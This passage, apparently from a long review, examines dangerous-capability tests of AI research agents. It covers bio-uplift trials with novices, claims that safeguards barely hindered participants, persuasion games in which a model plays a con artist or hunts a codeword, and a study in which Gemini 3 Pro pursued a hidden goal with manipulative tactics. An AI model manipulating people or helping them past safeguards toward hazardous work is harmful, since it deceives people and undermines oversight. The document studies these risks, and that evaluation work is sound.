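| LAB-Bench, practical research questions | Lower than with models | 42.2% | A model alone 60.5% |
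| Humanity's Last Exam | Lower than with models | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, three coding tasks | 16.7% on DNA fragment design | 77.8% on DNA fragment design | Both groups scored zero on another task |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No significant difference |

After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

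The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for the same kinds of question. Ten novices supplied the answers on six of the eight benchmarks, so the results may not generalise well to other novices, even though those ten answered many questions.

The benchmarks also leave more room for improvement than OpenAI's quizzes did. A virology question has several correct options, and participants score only if they choose exactly the right set, so a modest gain in knowledge can multiply the score. OpenAI gave partial credit, and its control groups already scored about 40% with a search engine. Differences in length, questions and safeguards could also explain why the two trials reached such different results.

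Models often did better alone than novices did with them, scoring almost twice as high on the molecular biology test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the models too little or used them badly. But the novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, so human judgement evidently helped on some questions. Some participants found exam questions posted online, which led the researchers to end that part of the study early.

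### Safeguards and deep research in the same trial

According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants who had models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The researchers conclude that current safeguards barely hinder misuse in realistic situations, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They used language models to sort participants' written comments into categories, and the sorting was unreliable. It recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model.

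Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems, which a safeguard might correctly allow. When the researchers tested four models on their own on Long-Form Virology, a more sensitive task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The trial therefore shows that novices could get expert-level help with related biology, but it provides less clear evidence about what happens when someone asks for help with a weapon.

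The trial also can't show how much Gemini Deep Research contributed. Participants could make only one request an hour and used the tool in 37.5% of the tasks where they had access to models. They chose when to use it, probably more often for hard questions, so comparing those tasks with the others would mix the tool's effect with the question's difficulty. They also had several other models available throughout.

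In the qualitative results, participants most often said the models helped most by explaining concepts (35%) or retrieving information (25%). But the researchers' analysis found that models increased the correction of major errors without significantly changing how much independent research people did. This suggests that catching mistakes may have helped more than gathering information, although this inference relies on the same rough sorting of comments.

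Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which models did not help participants, and the only one for which the researchers gave them the main paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues think providing the paper turned a test of finding literature into a test of interpreting it. If so, much of the benefit on a task like this may come from finding the right paper. But only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers had no comparison group without the paper. The models' refusals may also have removed some of the benefit, and the instructions accidentally omitted a section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria in one part of the task.

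### Trials of written plans

Several researchers have asked non-experts to write complete plans for a hypothetical attack and had experts grade the plans. This task is closer to a real threat than a quiz is because participants have to organise many steps, but it still only measures how well they can write a plan.

The think tank RAND ran an early trial with models from the summer of 2023. It compared 15 teams with and without models and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

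Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of an unnamed pre-release model. It involved 527 non-experts and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with only public tools, another used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

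The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale's range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The model met this standard only in the radiological scenario. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the researchers repeated the test and found no material improvement in that scenario.

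In biology, experts rated the instructions in 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, but the researchers found no material uplift, evidently because the overall improvements were not large enough. The standard for material uplift was demanding, so a real but smaller benefit would also count as a negative result.

A November 2026 trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* was smaller still. Ten novices planned with Beam, a model from the company Reflection, and ten with Kimi K3, a rival model. Reflection found no statistically significant difference between the groups and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The comparison alone can't support that conclusion because there was no group without a model. Both models could have helped substantially and equally.

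### From written help to laboratory work

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a larger effect on written protocols. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those who used only the internet. Writing a feasible protocol is harder than scoring well on a quiz, but the person still has to carry it out.

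Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested whether an AI tool that included deep research helped beginners do laboratory work. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, while the other five also had ChatGPT o1, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode.

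On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the tool made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers report that four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded after a second attempt, but they also say that only one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two. Experts had helped people in both groups who got stuck, so the final totals don't measure what participants could have done without the experts.

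The researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. This problem seemed to disappear with deep research, but participants said the answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed down the experiment.

The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no protocols. Three of their five tasks together modelled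 producing a virus from a genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). This is no sign of a benefit, but the numbers are very small. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed.

Other people had also expected a larger difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey conducted before the results came out. It covered 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts reported by Hong and colleagues were 12% without models and 27% with them.

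The models appeared to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

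The participants' behaviour may explain why models with high benchmark scores did not help them more. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they often suggested the wrong sequences or reagents. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

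During the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Opinions about an agent's usefulness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

### Whether such tests measure real risk

People who doubt that AI adds much biological risk often point out that written tests omit hands-on laboratory skill. Ho and Berg agree, but say that expert virologists don't seem to treat this skill as much more important than other obstacles. They add that some tacit knowledge isn't physical, so sceptics should still be somewhat worried when a model does well on written questions about it.

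Hong and colleagues' later results partly support this reply. They had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, yet more than half the control group managed it with only the internet. Molecular cloning, which also depends on choosing the right sequences and reagents, was much harder. So physical skill is not always the main obstacle, although these results come from a well-equipped laboratory with safety training.

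Equipment is another obstacle, since a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The trials provide one. Ho and Berg note that someone more worried about AI could answer that many people already have access to a laboratory. A trial that supplies the equipment is realistic for those people, but it could greatly overstate the chance of success for someone who has none.

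Laboratory trials can also understate the danger. A real attacker might work longer than eight weeks and be more determined than a paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are getting better at using models and newer tools make fewer errors.

Some of the dispute is hard to resolve because companies publish so little about their tests. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Novices with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk was five times that, or 125%. The threshold could not be reached if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic did not give the maximum. Publishing the range of scores would not help an attacker, though publishing the grading criteria might.

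Ho and Berg still supported Anthropic's decision to use stronger safeguards. They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could now make biological weapons, but couldn't rule it out.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models what a measured uplift would mean for society. Righetti, who was also a senior author of Hong and colleagues' trial, considers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately. The model multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, and how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic, and then estimates the number of deaths.

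To meet Righetti's threshold, a randomised trial would have to show that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and AI would also have to help people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, AI that met both conditions would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

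On this view, an improvement that looks small in a trial can matter a great deal, because millions of people have the relevant education. It also helps in interpreting Hong and colleagues' main result, a completion rate 1.4 percentage points lower in the model group, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, but it is evidence against a 10-point increase for those novices, with those models, over eight weeks.

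The estimates depend heavily on judgement because there have been very few biological attacks from which to estimate how many people would try. Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability after the threshold runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6%, but they could have made the same mistakes because they share the same scarce evidence. Righetti defends making such estimates because companies and governments already have to decide how much protection a capability requires. Stating each assumption separately at least shows where people disagree.

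### A trial that would isolate literature synthesis

None of these trials compares a deep research agent with the same model without its research tools. To do that, researchers could randomly assign novices to three groups:

- a search engine alone
- a search engine and a helpful-only model with no web access
- a search engine and the same model working as a deep research agent

Comparing the last two groups would measure what the agent's searching adds to the model's knowledge and the person's own searching, provided both groups used the browsing-trained model.

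Participants would need several days and enough deep research requests to follow up on what they found. The questions should be harmless substitutes for hazardous work, and researchers should decide in advance which ones depend on combining findings from scattered papers. If the agent helps by synthesizing literature, its advantage should be largest on those questions.

The researchers could give half of each group all the relevant papers at the start, to separate finding papers from combining them. If the agent's advantage then disappeared for those participants, it would have come mainly from finding the papers. Otherwise, the agent would also be helping people understand and combine them.

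Such a trial would have to be larger than OpenAI's. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% level, each group needs about:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.6 takes about 44 people per group, which is close to the size of OpenAI's groups. Detecting an effect of 0.26, the estimate from the abrin quiz, takes about 230 per group. Gupta and colleagues recruited more than 500 people, so a trial with two groups of 230 is feasible. Testing whether the agent's advantage changes by 0.26 when people already have the papers would take about four times as many participants.

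Researchers should also repeat the trial with people who have some laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that the benefit of AI may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some participants could then carry out their protocols with a harmless organism while the researchers record the time the agent saves and the time lost to its errors.

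## Persuasion tests and the decision to stop tracking persuasion

The biology trials measured what people could do with a model's help, while persuasion tests measure how a model's words affect someone else, who may not know that a model wrote them. A research agent could be more persuasive by finding facts to support its argument or information about the person it has to convince.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion in February 2025, meaning the model is as persuasive as typical human-written content. None of OpenAI's three tests measured how much the model's ability to do research adds to its persuasiveness.

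### An online forum and two games

ChangeMyView is named after a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then rated each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one.

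Deep research scored about 80–90% on the persuasion test, as did every other model in the comparison, so the test gives no evidence that an agent trained for research argues better than an ordinary chatbot. No model passed 95%, OpenAI's threshold for performing far better than humans. OpenAI doesn't say whether deep research could browse during the test.

The evaluators were also judging arguments addressed to somebody else. A person can recognise a good argument about taking off shoes in a friend's house (OpenAI's example) without changing their mind.

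The other two tests are games between language models, with GPT-4o as the target. In MakeMePay, GPT-4o has just received $100, and the tested model plays a con artist who tries to talk it into making a payment. Across 1,000 conversations, deep research scored 36%, apparently the share that ended in a payment. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o being able to guess the word afterwards. Deep research won 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did in the same role, while the much smaller o3-mini won 62% of the time.

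OpenAI turned browsing off in both games, reasoning that a conversation of this kind requires no outside information. That is fair for these games, since the simulated target has no employer, relatives or old posts for a con artist to look up. But the scores only measure how deep research performs in conversation, which is not what OpenAI trained it for. They don't show whether an agent would be more convincing if it read dozens of sources first. A trick that works on GPT-4o also may not work on a person.

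### Whether facts persuade people

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with human participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

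In each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Some came from the psychology of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

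Across the eight strategies, those that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, with a very wide 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. If that relationship is causal, an agent whose research added ten claims to a conversation would move opinions by another 3 points. But the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone.

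More facts also meant more errors. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The proportion fell when the models concentrated on facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, other strategies | Accurate claims, facts and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
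| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The combined system would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of these, or six or seven claims, would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

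The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. This suggests that a research agent could become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Searching may improve accuracy. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, deep research answered 86% correctly and o1 answered 55%, although the two also differ in their underlying model. A campaign built on accurate, well-cited facts would be harder to rebut than one built on fabrications, and it could still mislead by leaving out the other side.

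*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from Lin and colleagues' experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, where models persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Models' persuasiveness probably doesn't come only from facts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a persuader tried to steer someone taking an online quiz towards a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to succeed, for both right and wrong answers. An analysis of the wording suggested that the models expressed more conviction than the people did, which they can do without any research.

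None of these results isolates the effect of search. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, the instructions and the training, but did not compare the same model with and without web access. The models' training data may already have covered prominent British political issues well enough for them to argue persuasively. Search might add more on a local dispute or last week's news, which training data covers little or not at all.

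### The argument from cost

OpenAI gave practical reasons for not worrying much about deep research. It acknowledged that the agent "writes impressive structured arguments", but the agent used a lot of computing power, took a long time to answer and limited users to few requests. OpenAI argued that someone running a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper, faster and less verbose model.

This described the product reasonably well in February 2025, and the codeword game offers some support, since the small, cheap o3-mini won far more often. The argument is weaker as a general claim because most of those obstacles were temporary. At launch, users needed a $200-a-month subscription, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was soon planning to bring the tool to free accounts, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Will Make Its $200 Deep Research Model Available*.

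The prices that developers later paid give a better idea of what a single report costs. OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* page lists $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. According to The Decoder, web searches cost $10 per 1,000. A run that read 500,000 tokens, produced 20,000 and made 50 searches would cost about $6.30.

That would be expensive for a single social media post. But a campaign doesn't have to research every message separately. It could commission one report and have a cheap chatbot turn it into thousands of messages or conversations. If the research costs *R*, the campaign sends *N* messages, and each message costs *c* to write, the average cost per message is:

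*R*/*N* + *c*

If the research costs $6.30 and is used for 10,000 messages, it adds less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each message. Speed and verbosity also matter little here, because the recipients never see the report or wait for it. OpenAI assessed deep research as a standalone tool for mass persuasion, but a campaign would be more likely to use it alongside other models.

Cost matters even less when the target is one person. Suppose a fraudster stands to gain an amount *V*, and research raises the chance of success by Δ*p*. The research pays for itself if:

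Δ*p* × *V* > *R*

If *V* is $50,000, an improvement of little more than 0.01 percentage points would be enough to cover the $6.30.

Research on a target may not bring even that improvement. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model information about the participant's attitudes, politics and background increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The evidence conflicts, however, as Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matz and colleagues that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive. These studies are also a poor guide to fraud, because a fraudster may use personal details to impersonate a colleague or a bank rather than to choose a better argument about tax policy.

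Even with a cheap model, a mass campaign has to get people to engage with it. Participants in the British experiments received a fixed payment and had to stay for only two exchanges, though they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot. A single written message is easier to distribute, but conversations with the same models were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, but in the quiz experiment the models' influence waned over repeated interactions. OpenAI's investigations suggest that real influence operations often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which none of its three tests measured.

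### The delayed release to developers

When OpenAI published the Deep Research card on 25 February 2025, the agent was available only in ChatGPT. Outside developers could not build it into their own software through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model. This restriction is somewhat relevant to persuasion because a program can send requests in bulk and pass the results straight to another model.

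In the original card, OpenAI linked its decision to keep deep research out of its API for now to its work on persuasion, which TechCrunch reported in *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that it had worded the card incorrectly and that the two were separate. It revised the card, and TechCrunch added a correction to its article. In the revised card, OpenAI still says that it is reconsidering how it assesses persuasion, but no longer mentions the API in that connection.

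The delay is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI considered deep research too persuasive to give to developers. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of which version was right, but the correction is consistent with the Medium rating, which allowed deployment.

On 15 April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In late June, it gave developers access to deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini through the API. HyperAI's *OpenAI Opens Up Deep Research Model API, Cuts Web Search Prices* lists model names dated 26 June 2025. In the same release, OpenAI added notifications that told a developer's software when a report was ready, so nobody had to wait for it. Four months after the card, two of the practical obstacles OpenAI had cited, slow answers and restricted access, had become much less important.

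### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones persuasion failed.

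Severity is the most likely obstacle to tracking persuasion. A covert campaign that swung an election could do great damage without killing anyone, and that damage would be very hard to express in dollars. Influence also tends to work gradually, so the harm may not be immediate, though an election result is difficult to reverse. Persuasion more plausibly counts as net new. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 nobody could hold a separate, well-informed conversation with each of a million people for a few cents apiece.

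OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and the company trains its models accordingly. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse such as influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

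Some of these measures may be more useful against a real campaign than a score on a codeword game. However, none of them would show before release that a model has become much more persuasive, or require OpenAI to withhold it. The beta framework would have blocked deployment of a model rated High for persuasion after safety measures.

Several critics quoted in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) objected to losing that check. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that the change ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian countries. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy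 & Technology was concerned that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted some of the other changes but not the decision to stop tracking persuasion. He had considered persuasion one of the original framework's strengths, partly because similar policies at other companies left it out. He also objected that OpenAI had not made it a Research Category, the label for capabilities that need more study before the company can track them. The Research Category for long-range autonomy covers a small part of the subject, because it includes models that can carry out an attack without human direction, deceiving people where necessary.

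Others thought the change was sensible. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously considered it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service. The researcher said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, and that the risk was less clearly defined and less clearly harmful than help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn note that persuasion can also be useful, since chatbots have led people to question conspiracy theories.

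The scores give Bogen's concern only modest support. Models were already close to the 95% mark on ChangeMyView, but OpenAI's successive models had clustered in the same range without passing it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points of persuasion. A change in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o after initial training added 3.5 points between August 2024 and March 2025. So a company could make a model considerably more persuasive in an ordinary update, without building a larger one and perhaps without intending to, and routine testing would catch that kind of change.

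OpenAI brought persuasion back into its formal risk policies in May 2026, though not into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The document sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and for weapons but none for manipulation, where it describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. The company still believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

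### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still included manipulation. xAI also assesses manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

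Google DeepMind's threshold also requires severe harm, and Google DeepMind describes it as exploratory. The company still tests for the capability and sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may be getting close. A company can therefore set a high bar for severity and continue to measure persuasion.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than material that involved no generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold.

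Akbulut and colleagues later described the method and published fuller results from nine studies of the same model, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the rest. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

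On public policy, the model changed more opinions than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations. On investment, it affected both opinions and decisions about money. The results for health were mixed. When it was not instructed to manipulate, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a company that tests only British or American users could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

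Some of the model's advantage probably came from the format, because participants in the model group had a conversation while those in the control group read cards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuades people more than static text from the same model, so a model could outperform the cards without being unusually skilled at manipulation.

The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not, but the model was about equally effective at changing opinions on policy either way. Like the fabricated claims in the British experiments, the manipulative tactics did not explain the model's persuasiveness.

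*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits their emotional and cognitive weaknesses. A research agent that gathers thirty accurate facts on one side of a question and none on the other fits neither description well, which makes it hard to judge. The eight tactics that the researchers counted would not reveal this one-sidedness. Measuring changes in people's opinions could, but these studies used fictitious investment funds and supplements, so an agent would have found nothing about them online.

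King writes that Google DeepMind will next examine how audio, video, images and agentic capabilities contribute to manipulation. The most useful test for a research agent would compare the same model with and without web access on real issues, and measure both how far opinions move and how one-sided the evidence is.

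## Which research agents have published results

OpenAI has published dangerous-capability results for two research agents, deep research and ChatGPT agent. No other major developer appears to have done this for its research product. Google, Anthropic and xAI test the models behind their products, so outsiders have to assume that a model's results also hold for the agent. Perplexity and Alibaba do not appear to have published any for their research agents either.

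### What each developer has tested

Google released a new version of its Deep Research agent in December 2025. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) says that the agent runs on Gemini 3 Pro and that Google used reinforcement learning to improve its multi-step searching. It gives the agent's scores on research benchmarks but no safety results.

Google DeepMind published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro the month before the new Deep Research agent came out. Neither that report nor Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a shorter document that lists the services offering the model, mentions Deep Research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for the next model, does not mention it either, although the agent had been available for two months by then. Both cards list the Gemini API, through which developers use the agent, so Google may regard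 the agent as covered.

Anthropic's Research feature has its Claude models search the web and write a cited report. Anthropic does not appear to have published separate results for Research, but its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an unusually wide range of biology tests, including a trial with novices, long virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

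xAI's equivalent is DeepSearch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers two versions of the model, one for developers and one for the web. In its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, xAI distinguishes between a single-agent mode and a multi-agent mode, and assesses CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation. The company therefore treats some agent features as ways of running a model, but it does not appear to have reported results for DeepSearch as a product.

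Perplexity relies partly on other companies' models. The model that answers a given question may have a system card, but its developer did not test it with Perplexity's search system and instructions. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch has open weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and connect it to other tools. The medical tests by Wang and colleagues measured that agent's accuracy, not how much it could help with something dangerous.

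In the table, a dash means that no published result or setting is known.

| Product | Main document | Domains tested | Web search during tests | What the results cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI deep research, on early o3 | Deep Research card, February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, persuasion, autonomy | On in some tests, off in others | The agent |
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 | Mainly biology and cyber | On in biology, mostly off in cyber | The agent |
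| OpenAI deep research, on GPT-5.2 | No separate card known | — | — | — |
| Gemini Deep Research, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro safety report, November 2025 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | On in cyber, not stated for CBRN | The base model |
| Gemini Deep Research and Deep Research Max, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, February 2026 | The same five | Not stated | The base model |
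| Anthropic Research | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card, May 2025 | CBRN and others | — | The base models |
| xAI DeepSearch | Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | — | The model |
| Perplexity Deep Research | None known | — | — | — |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | None known | — | — | — |

### What Google found in biology

Google DeepMind rates its models against critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets a lower alert threshold for each level. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the critical level nor the alert threshold.

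An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Before rating Gemini 3 Pro, the company revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro's lower rating is therefore not evidence that it knows less biology. It did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench's practical research questions and about as well on virology troubleshooting.

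In the most relevant tests, experts tried to get hazardous help from the model. For each stage of a scenario, they compared its answers with a short summary of what someone could find using only the internet. They found that the model added minimal help. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the benefits were largely limited to "time savings through the efficient synthesis of public information". Outside testers similarly concluded that, in chemistry and biology, the model might save time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes set them back.

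Google built Deep Research to save time by synthesising public information. Google DeepMind judged that the time Gemini 3 Pro saved was not enough to cause severe harm, but an agent that reads hundreds of sources might save more. Its report doesn't specify whether the model could search the web in the CBRN tests. If it could not, the tests did not cover the agent's most distinctive ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the CBRN alert threshold in February 2026. Google DeepMind described the information it gave as "highly accurate and actionable", compared with "accurate and occasionally actionable" for Gemini 3 Pro, but the newer model still failed to provide novel or sufficiently detailed instructions for critical stages. The card gives no CBRN scores, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the release,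 criticises this lack of detail.

In an April 2026 addition to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower than its critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN against both kinds of level. The report's chapters on misuse are organized by category of harm, not by the products that use the model.

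### Hacking tests with a search tool

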